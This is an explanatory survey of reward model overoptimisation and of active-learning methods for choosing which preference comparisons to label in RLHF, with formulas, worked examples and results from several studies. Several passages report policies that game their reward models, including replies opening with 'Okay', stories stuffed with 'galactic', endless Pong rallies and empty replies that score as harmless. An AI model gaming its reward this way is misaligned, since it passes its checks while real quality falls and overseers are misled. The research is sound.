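A reward model fitted to few labels makes mistakes, and a policy trained on it tends to learn behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. If the model overrates long replies, the policy learns to write longer ones. *Overoptimisation* occurs when predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

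Even when a reward model's errors are random, the responses it scores highest tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Suppose true quality and the model's error are independent and vary equally, both following bell curves. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average in expectation, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This effect alone would never make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a decline needs some other cause, such as errors that grow as the policy produces less familiar responses.

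To measure the decline, they let a large reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of chatbot responses, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the gold one. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two policies spread their probability over possible responses. With d as its square root, the true reward followed these curves:

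- Choosing the best of n responses: R = d(α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for the first curve, picking the response with the small model's highest score from about 150 gives d = 2 and a true gain of 1. Picking from 22,000 gives d = 3 and a true gain of only 0.75, though the small model's score for that response is higher.

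Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave higher true reward and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted hardly better than chance, and larger models needed nearly as many comparisons to improve on that. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many labels helped substantially. They couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of label count.

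*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in the paper's simplified model the labels give no information about any other response. So no method can do better than pick the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses lies at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, and lower if only some of them suit the prompt.

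In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under both. The formula fit nearly as well when random noise reversed a third of the labels. One smooth curve also fit the whole range from 600 labels up, which suggests that the threshold near 2,000 was specific to the older experiment.

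Taken literally, the formula implies that going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by less than 4%. The extra 10,000 would cost $1.8 million at $180 per usable expert label. The fitted curves include a constant that changes the percentage, and a small gain may still be worth buying. The formula also gives a rule for when to stop: K should grow only in proportion to log M. In best-of-n selection, the number of candidates can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

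Neither of these studies used human labels for its measurements, and Aouad and colleagues selected among responses without training a policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used human labels and trained a policy, with a current 35-billion-parameter language model. One reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgements of counselling replies, and another from readers' preferences between stories. The rewards predicted by both models kept rising over 200 training steps. But on outside benchmarks, which the researchers used to estimate true quality, counselling scores fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and creative writing scores from 58.9 to 54.8.

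During training, the share of the policy's counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story it wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An "Okay" does no harm in a single reply, so a psychologist comparing two replies might well prefer the one that has it. The fault is visible only across many replies, so people can't detect it by comparing two at a time.

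Baldo and colleagues confirm that overoptimisation persists in current models, but they didn't vary the number of labels, so their results don't show how overoptimisation depends on it. They add that developers now mostly train on automatic checks where these exist, as in mathematics and code, because such rewards stay useful through much longer training.

### Why fresh labels help

Once the policy's behaviour has drifted away from what people labelled, the reward model's scores are extrapolations that may be wrong. New labels on current behaviour test those scores. For example, a policy playing Pong may learn to rally endlessly because the reward model scores rallies highly. A person who compares one of these rallies with a winning shot will choose the shot, and training on that label lowers the reward model's score for rallies. Ten thousand more labels on the clumsy play of an untrained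 policy might never include such a comparison.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied overoptimisation over four rounds of training. In each round, a simulated rater judged the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model was trained on the labels, and the policy was trained again. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. For most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

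Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds together gave by far the best results. Old labels therefore keep some value after the policy has changed, and reusing them takes only computing time. But the later reward models had more labels as well as fresher ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their freshness. The Pong result is better evidence that fresh labels help, because the run with all its labels at the start had nearly as many as the run that spread them out.

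Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so restarting each round from the original policy was safer. A developer who notices the problem late may have to pay for the training again as well as for the labels.

Christiano and colleagues spread out their labels with this in mind. On the robotics tasks they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and the rest at a gradually falling rate, so that the reward model was useful early but could still be updated as the policy changed. Spreading out the labels doesn't always work, though. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad behaviours they had discovered, and the new policy still ended up exploiting it.

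## Measuring how much an answer would teach

A policy in training produces millions of clips or replies, so a project that can pay for 1,000 labels must choose which ones people will judge. The simplest method is to choose at random. In *active learning*, the learner picks the cases instead. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as getting the best possible model from the least data.

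An acquisition function A(q) gives each candidate query q a score. The software scores a pool of candidates, sends the highest-scoring one to a person, updates the reward model with the answer, and scores the pool again. Large projects usually send high-scoring queries in batches, because retraining after every answer would keep the raters waiting.

A poor acquisition function can be worse than random choice, as it was on some tasks in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

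### Two reasons for being unsure

*Uncertainty sampling* selects the comparison whose answer is hardest to predict. If the reward model gives a probability p that a person will prefer the first response, the usual score is the entropy of the answer in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

A prediction of 50% can have two causes. The reward model may have had too few labels to learn what people prefer. This is *model uncertainty*, and more labels would remove it. Or the two responses may be equally good, so that people split evenly. This is *answer noise*, which more labels can't remove. Entropy is the same in both cases, so software that selects comparisons by entropy keeps returning to borderline cases and to those where the answers are noisiest, as Houlsby and colleagues describe.

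An *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on different samples of the labels, helps to tell the two causes apart. Suppose every member predicts 0.5 for pair A, while for pair B half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling scores each at 1 bit. But the members already agree that people will split evenly on pair A. On pair B, at least half the members are badly wrong, and a single answer would give strong evidence about which half.

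*Ensemble disagreement* measures how far the predictions spread, usually by their variance. With M members, where p_m is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average, the score is

(1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The variance is 0 for pair A and 0.16 for pair B, so choosing the pair with the higher variance selects the more useful question here. But variance doesn't account for how noisy the answer will be.

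*Expected information gain* does, by subtracting the answer noise from the total uncertainty:

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Pair A scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and pair B scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. Before anyone answers the query about pair B, each half of the ensemble is equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person prefers the first response, the half that predicted 0.9 becomes 90% likely to be right, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The opposite answer leaves the same amount, so either answer removes 0.53 bits. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the two calculations always agree, but that the one using Bayes' rule requires updating the model separately for every candidate and every possible answer. With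 10,000 comparisons, choosing one query this way takes 20,000 updates, while the calculation from predictions needs none.

Two more pairs show where variance and information gain part ways:

| Pair | Half predict | Half predict | Entropy of average (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
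| D | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Pairs C and D have the same variance, but D offers twice as much information. A person choosing the second response in D would rule out half of the ensemble, whereas either answer to C would only shift the probabilities of the ensemble's members. Uncertainty sampling ranks D last of the four pairs.

Each further answer to the same question adds less information. Once one person has answered the query about pair B, a second person's independent answer adds only 0.21 bits.

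Information gain fails when the members of an ensemble share a mistake. If they all predict a 0.9 probability that people prefer one response, but people prefer the other, the pair's score is 0 and gives no reason to request a label. Including some randomly chosen pairs protects against this at little expense.

The formula also evaluates only one query at a time. Finding the best sequence of queries is too hard to compute in general, but *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that picking the best single query each time collects at least 95% as much information as the best sequence when allowed about three times as many queries. The proof assumes a finite pool of queries and exact calculations.

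### Covering all the features

Statisticians have a longer-established approach called *optimal experimental design*. It is easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of d numerical features of a response, such as its length and its number of factual errors. Let Δφ be the list of differences between the features of two responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the information that one comparison carries about the weights as

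I(q) = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

The Fisher information matrix is a d × d table of numbers. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. A comparison is therefore most informative when the responses have very different features but are close enough in quality that the answer isn't obvious in advance.

In the common *D-optimal* version, the software picks the set of queries that maximises log det Σ I(q), the logarithm of the determinant of the summed matrices. The determinant measures how precisely the labels can be used to estimate all the weights together, and it is zero if the labels give no information about one of them. For example, if 100 labelled pairs differed only in length, the next pair should differ in accuracy.

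*Active Reward Modeling* applies this to language models by treating everything below the reward model's last layer as a fixed set of features. It finds that labelling is more efficient when the comparisons include replies to different prompts as well as replies to the same prompt.

The formula requires a value for p, which depends on the same weights that the labels will be used to estimate, so developers have to calculate p from their current estimate of the weights. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. D-optimal design is also meant to estimate every weight precisely, including those that have no effect on what the policy does.

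### Answers that could change the policy

The purpose of the reward model is to train a good policy, and it can be wrong about many things without making the policy worse. *Value of information* counts only the improvement in the policy. With G(π) as the total reward that policy π would collect, the value of a query is

E[ max_π E(G(π) | answer) ] − max_π E(G(π))

or the expected reward of the best policy after the answer, minus that of the best policy now. Suppose policy 1 would earn a reward of 1 if the first half of the ensemble is right about pair B and 0 if the second half is, and policy 2 would earn the reverse. At the moment each has an expected reward of 0.5. After one answer, the better choice has an expected reward of 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.4. But if policy 1 would earn more than policy 2 whichever half is right, the answer is worth nothing, even though it still carries 0.53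 bits.

In principle, this is the quantity that matters to a project. Computing it requires finding the best policy again for every possible answer to every candidate query, which usually means a new training run each time. The quantity can also undervalue a query whose answer is useful only together with the answer to another query.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes IDRL, a compromise between the two measures. The paper illustrates it with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods on a grid, and the robot can take only four steps. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward asks about all four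 foods, while IDRL asks only about the apple and the corn.

IDRL first builds a set of candidate policies. It draws several reward functions that are consistent with the labels so far and trains a policy for each. Then it takes two steps:

1. Find the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, for which the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) is most uncertain.
2. Ask the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

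In the food example, suppose the four ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference between the routes is the apple's rating minus the corn's, so its variance is 2. Learning the exact rating of either food reduces this variance to 1, and learning both reduces it to 0. Learning the cherry's rating leaves it at 2.

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated raters. In one task, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the policy trained with IDRL scored 2.4 points of reward below the best policy. The shortfall was 11.8 points when clips were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen for information about the reward everywhere. Those two methods used clips from the whole corridor, including stretches the policy couldn't yet reach. IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved further along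 as the policy improved.

In a simple driving simulation, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On a set of standard walking and balancing tasks, it learned faster on average with 1,400 comparisons, but it did worse than random choice on a few of the tasks, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah.

Training three extra candidate policies on those tasks raised the total time on one graphics chip from about 20 hours to about 80. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 60 hours cost $120, less than the $180 for one usable expert label. But if one training run of a large language model costs $1 million, three more candidates could cost another $3 million, and the saving in labels would have to be very large to pay for them.

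IDRL can also leave the reward model inaccurate in states that no plausible policy visits. Lindner and colleagues warn that it may then generalise poorly to a new environment.

The same approach works outside reinforcement learning. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare possible outcomes for patients and selects the comparisons that reveal most about a treatment's effect on a given kind of patient. The clinicians' available time sets the number of queries.

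### Questions that people can answer

A question may be impossible for a person to answer even though a correct answer would teach a lot. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it picks up plates. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. A correct answer to "4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?" would eliminate half of the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

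An earlier method called *volume removal* tends to produce such questions. It scores a query by the share of possible reward functions that the answer is expected to eliminate. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a comparison of two identical clips gets the highest possible score, because the score depends only on the average prediction. That average is 0.5 for both pair A and pair B, so they score the same even though people could answer B much more reliably.

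Information gain gives that credit through its second term, the average entropy of the individual predictions. This average also estimates how unsure the person will be, whatever their preferences turn out to be. The best query is therefore one whose answer the software can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the simulations, they also watched the behaviour each method had learned and preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

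This protection depends on an accurate model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts indecision when two clips have similar rewards, but people can also be undecided when clips with different rewards look alike. Suppose two clips differ only slightly in the angle of a joint, and one reward model predicts a 0.9 chance that the person will prefer the first clip while another predicts 0.1. The expected information from the answer is then 0.53 bits, but a person who can't see the difference will answer at random, and the answer will provide no information. Hejna and Sadigh's volunteers probably faced pairs of this kind.

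One remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. At their setting of δ = 1, a person comparing two clips with the same reward chooses "about equal" 46% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

People may also overlook some features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature in each query a separate weight for its influence on the answer. The robot can then direct a person's attention to the feature it needs to learn about and choose clips that differ in that feature.

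### Price and choice of rater

Information scores don't account for the cost of an answer, so a project with a fixed budget should divide each question's expected information by its cost. Suppose a query like pair B takes an expert 20 minutes and costs $56.67 in wages, while a simpler one takes 5 minutes, costs $14.17, and is expected to yield only 0.2 bits. The first yields 0.94 bits per $100 and the second 1.4, so the simpler question is better value.

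Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost instead. This requires setting a price per bit, but it also shows when to stop. At $100 per bit, the first query is worth $53 and costs $57, so it isn't worth asking, while the second is worth $20 and costs $14, so it is. They prove that the software should stop as soon as every remaining query is worth less than it costs, because a query's expected information doesn't increase as other answers come in, so later questions couldn't recover the loss.

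The choice of rater matters as well. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability β, so that the probability of preferring the first response becomes

P = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))]

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two responses. A rater with β = 0 answers at random. Suppose that for pair B, a rater with β = 1 would choose the better response 90% of the time. A rater with β = 0.5 would then choose it 75% of the time, and the expected information falls from 0.53 to 0.19 bits. The less reliable rater is the better value only at less than about 36% of the price, or $20 if the expert costs $56.67. The software can calculate this for every combination of query and rater and pick the best.

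A single β per rater is a simplification, because a doctor who judges medical answers well may judge computer code poorly. Liu and colleagues describe a method that lets reliability vary with the type of conversation and uses a D-optimal criterion to choose the conversation and the rater together.

β also describes only random errors. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that collecting M independent labels per comparison can reduce the random part of the error by a factor of √M, but that every method retains an error in proportion to the systematic faults in the labels. A hundred raters per question can make the random part ten times smaller and leave a shared prejudice as it was.

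### How few queries can be enough

Mathematicians have tried to prove how many labels preference learning needs. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, show that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has N prompts with two possible responses each, and the true reward depends on two features of the response. On all but one of the prompts, the better response scores higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the remaining prompt, which is rare, the better response scores lower on the first feature but higher, by a larger margin, on the second.

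With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the random sample misses the rare prompt and that every answer favours the response with more of the first feature. The reward model then puts all its weight on that feature and picks the worse response to the rare prompt. More labels on the ordinary prompts wouldn't correct this.

Das and colleagues measure a policy by its performance on the prompt where it does worst. A mistake on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly change the average over all prompts. The worst case is the more relevant measure if that rare prompt is, say, a request for help with a dangerous drug combination.

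The method of Das, Chakraborty and colleagues always requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty. Its error on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. In the published version of their paper (2025), they add that in some problems no method can get this error below about d/√T.

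The guarantee also contains a factor that grows when answers are very predictable, because a predictable label provides little information. In the example with 10,000 prompts, this factor is so large that the guarantee is useless at 100 labels, although the method would reach the rare prompt by its second query. The theorem can therefore greatly understate how well the method works.

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a limit on the total number of queries. Their algorithm asks a person only when a pair of responses differs in ways that earlier labels haven't covered. However long it runs, it needs on the order of

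d² / Δ²

queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. As before, d is the number of features. Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and a worse one, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. A small Δ makes learning expensive because many noisy answers are necessary to detect a small difference.

Ji and colleagues report a smallest gap of 0.5 on a ten-point scale in one widely used dataset, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.05. With 10 features, the formula gives 100 / 0.0025 = 40,000 queries. But Liu and colleagues list 8,192 features for LLaMA 70B, an older open-weight language model, which raises the result to about 27 billion. Even at two cents each, those labels would cost more than $500 million. Developers train useful reward models on tens of thousands of labels, so either far fewer features matter in practice or the bound is very loose. The bound shows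 how the need for labels grows, but a project can't use it to set a budget.

### Concentrating on the undecided pairs

The bounds of Das and Ji depend on the hardest case a problem might contain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a bound that adapts to the problem at hand. Zhao and Jun aim to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection.

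Suppose we estimate from the current labels that the reward difference between two responses is between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.7 for another. The better response in the first pair is already known, because the whole interval is above zero. Standard experimental design would still choose that pair to label next, because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm scores each pair by half the width of its interval minus the distance of its centre from zero. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the algorithm chooses the second.

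They compare the two strategies on a problem with d unrelated pairs. All but one of the pairs are easy, and the last has a reward difference of only ε. The standard strategy needs about d/ε² labels, and theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun's main guarantee applies to a more elaborate algorithm. The number of labels it needs depends chiefly on

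ρ* = min_λ max_z ‖z‖² / (zᵀθ)²

Here z is the difference in features for one pair, θ the true weights, and λ the share of the labels that goes to each pair. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the pair under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of its true reward difference. So ρ* is the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best possible allocation. Zhao and Jun also prove that any reliable method needs a number of labels roughly in proportion to ρ*, as long as no answer is close to certain. To get the guarantee, the algorithm has to collect labels for all its chosen pairs a second time at the end, because the proof requires labels that didn't influence which pairs the algorithm asked about.

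In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie. People would pick the better response there only 52.5% of the time, and a policy that chose the worse one would lose very little, so by value of information most of those labels are wasted. Zhao and Jun answer this kind of objection by arguing that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, since a model that finds only the best one may still confuse the second with the third. That is a good reason to ask about moderately close pairs, but a weak reason to pay an expert to settle a difference the expert can barely detect.

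### Assumptions that large networks break

The main theorems in Das et al., Ji et al., and Zhao and Jun assume the reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features. A large network learns its features during training, so each round of labels may change them and make uncertainty estimates based on the old features out of date. Das et al. extend their analysis to some non-linear rewards, but they still have to limit how complex the reward can be.

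The wrong kind of reward model can cancel the benefit of choosing good questions. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), predicting preferences with 10% error took 958 queries when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a score that combined information gain with a second measure. A linear reward model never reached 10% error, even with the best of these selection methods, because the true reward wasn't linear.

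The theorems also assume that people's mistakes follow a known formula, usually Bradley-Terry, and that the same reward function underlies every answer. Raters who disagree about what is good, or who all overlook the same fault, violate these assumptions however small the reward model is. Ji and colleagues further assume that Δ is known in advance. In practice they suggest trying several values, and the labels for those trials count towards the label budget.

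Uncertainty is hard to calculate for a large network. Measuring information gain requires many different reward models that all fit the labels, and training each one separately takes a lot of compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces the compute needed by varying the network along a small number of directions instead of changing all its weights.

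Ji and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover the version of their method they use on language models. That version asks a person for a label only when a single model predicts similar rewards for both responses, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. In their main experiment, the threshold for the difference in predicted reward is 1.3, so the method would ask for a label on pair A, where the difference is 0. If the model predicted 0.9 for pair B, the difference would be 2.2, and the method would train on that prediction without asking a person, even though half of the ensemble contradicts it.

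## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

An acquisition function is worth using only if a model learns more from the questions it picks than from the same number of random ones. Researchers have tested this many times and found anything from a large saving in labels to none, partly because they compared different things.

A fair test gives both methods the same label budget and puts as much effort into tuning the random baseline as the active method. It also counts the cost of selection. If c is the price of a usable label and S the extra computing that selection needs, choosing questions pays when

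(N_random − N_active) × c > S

where N_random and N_active are the numbers of labels the two methods need to reach the same quality.

A test of chosen questions also needs a task where the labels affect the result. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in some standard collections of recorded robot behaviour with the same number. On many of them, training still produced about as good a policy, so those collections can't show whether one way of choosing questions is better than another. With expert recordings of a hopping robot, for example, the policy scored 617 with the constant reward and 572 with the true one.

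Who answers the questions also matters. Most experiments use a simulated rater. In a few, people answer live. In others, researchers reuse labels that people gave earlier, so the software can choose only among pairs that have already been judged.

### Ten times fewer labels than offline training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model and collected one comparison for each of 200,000 training prompts. Their simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It computed a reward for each of the two responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the rewards into a probability of preferring each one, and chose at random with those probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response with the lower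 reward.

Their best method handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, which all sit on top of one shared language model, predicts the preference for every pair.
3. The software sends the rater the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble.
4. The answers update the reward model and the ensemble.
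5. The reward model updates the policy, and the loop starts again with 64 new prompts.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection can send the first pair to a human labeller, though the model would learn almost nothing from the label.

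The researchers compared their method with offline RLHF, which here means collecting every label on the starting policy's responses, then fitting the reward model, then training the policy. They measured the win rate, the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

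The tenfold saving therefore combines two changes. The new method keeps updating the policy and asking about its latest responses, and it also chooses which pairs the rater compares. To separate these effects, Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that sends the rater two of the 16 responses at random. They conclude that each change brings a large gain, but they give a ratio only for the full method against offline RLHF. Choosing pairs alone must save less than tenfold, since online updating with random pairs already did much better than offline training.

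Asghari and colleagues also tested a scheme that retrains from scratch after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so it had not yet updated its policy at the 20,000-label mark. The online versions perform well partly because the team added a small positive number to every training signal. This prevented the collapse that earlier online methods suffered after improving for a while.

Their 1,000-fold saving is a forecast. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the curve

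w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

choosing a and b separately for each method. Extended far enough, the curves put the full method at 1 million labels level with offline RLHF at 1 billion. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so this stretches the offline curve 5,000-fold.

The forecast is sensitive to r, the full method's b divided by the offline method's b. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(r − 1). For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, r has to be about 2.2. If r were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula assumes that, with enough labels, either policy would win practically every comparison.

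### No consistent gain over random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chosen pairs with random ones, using online updating for both. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Automatic judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels. The prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following.

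Their learning method was *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which does without a separate reward model. DPO treats

β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the reward for response y to prompt x. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β is a constant. Each comparison trains the policy directly, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other one.

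The selection rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable. From those prompts, it picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

The results cover 27 combinations of model, judge and type of prompt, mostly with three runs each. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and chosen pairs in 10, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Random pairs did better in all six combinations with a judge from the GPT-5 family. For the 7-billion-parameter model judged by GPT-5 itself, the win rates were 55% with random pairs and 49% with chosen ones.

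Oh and colleagues did find one benefit to choosing pairs. On the harmlessness prompts, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the same model trained on chosen pairs lost almost nothing. In one of the random-pair runs, the model gave empty replies to all 16 sample prompts while its win rate rose above 70%, since an empty reply is harmless.

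But the evidence that selection prevents collapses is weak. The loss of 9.6 points has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what would result if one run in three collapsed. The opposite also happened on general instructions with the weakest judge, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama lost 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, and it is for a method that brings no gain. But at $2 per chip-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost only about 10 cents. If a cycle yielded only one label, that would be five times the two-cent wage for a quick comparison, but far less than the $180 for a usable expert label. Selection would pay for itself many times over if it saved even 1% of expert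 labels.

### Why both results can hold

The results conflict partly because their baselines differ. Oh and colleagues compared their chosen pairs with random pairs from an up-to-date policy, whereas the tenfold saving is relative to a method that never collects labels on the updated policy's responses. The closest equivalent to Oh and colleagues' baseline in the DeepMind experiments is the online version with random pairs. Choosing pairs still improved on that version, but the researchers don't report how many labels it saved.

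The selection rule also affects the results. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used DPO throughout and changed only how pairs were chosen, with reward models as raters. A rule based on the gap in implied reward, from the same earlier work that Oh and colleagues drew on, did well on a Gemma model but did worse than random choice on Llama 2. The paper's own rule, which picks pairs that would push the policy's weights in directions that earlier pairs hadn't, did better than random choice.

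Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result to pairs with a large gap becoming less useful as training goes on. Early in training, the policy's implied rewards are often wrong, so labelling such a pair may expose a mistake. Later, the policy already ranks most of these pairs correctly, so labelling them teaches it little.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about gaps. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers by one of several rules, and asked an AI judge which was better. They then used each resulting dataset twice, once to train a reward model and once to train a policy with DPO. These are the gains over the untrained model, in points out of 100:

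| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The researchers count differences of at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as significant. Choosing the most uncertain pairs, which is close to what the DeepMind team did, was clearly worse than random choice with DPO. For the reward model it was slightly better, but the difference was just within the noise. Choosing pairs with a large gap worked best. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen that way, the policy was better than with 60,000 random ones, which is the source of the claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match its performance with a full dataset.

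*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why DPO benefits from clear contrasts. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues calculate how much the predicted preference varies from one pair of responses to another. They prove that the size of DPO's update on a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. "Are you an AI assistant?" gets much the same answer every time, so the variance is low and DPO can learn little from it. "How to hack a computer?" can draw anything from a refusal to full instructions, so its variance is high. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset. An AI model made the labels in that experiment, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human.

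Much of the conflict probably arises because reward models and DPO use comparisons differently. A reward model uses a comparison to correct its predictions, so pairs it is uncertain about are helpful. DPO uses a comparison as an example of what to write and what to avoid, so two equally good responses make a poor example. The DeepMind method can meet both needs because the rater judges the uncertain pair, while the policy also trains on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, which nobody has to label. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it by using the DeepMind rule and its reward model in Oh and colleagues' setting.

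It also leaves a puzzle, because Oh and colleagues did choose pairs with large gaps. Their responses all came from one small policy. A possible explanation is that their large predicted gaps were often prediction errors, while the gaps between responses from thirty models of very different ability were real.

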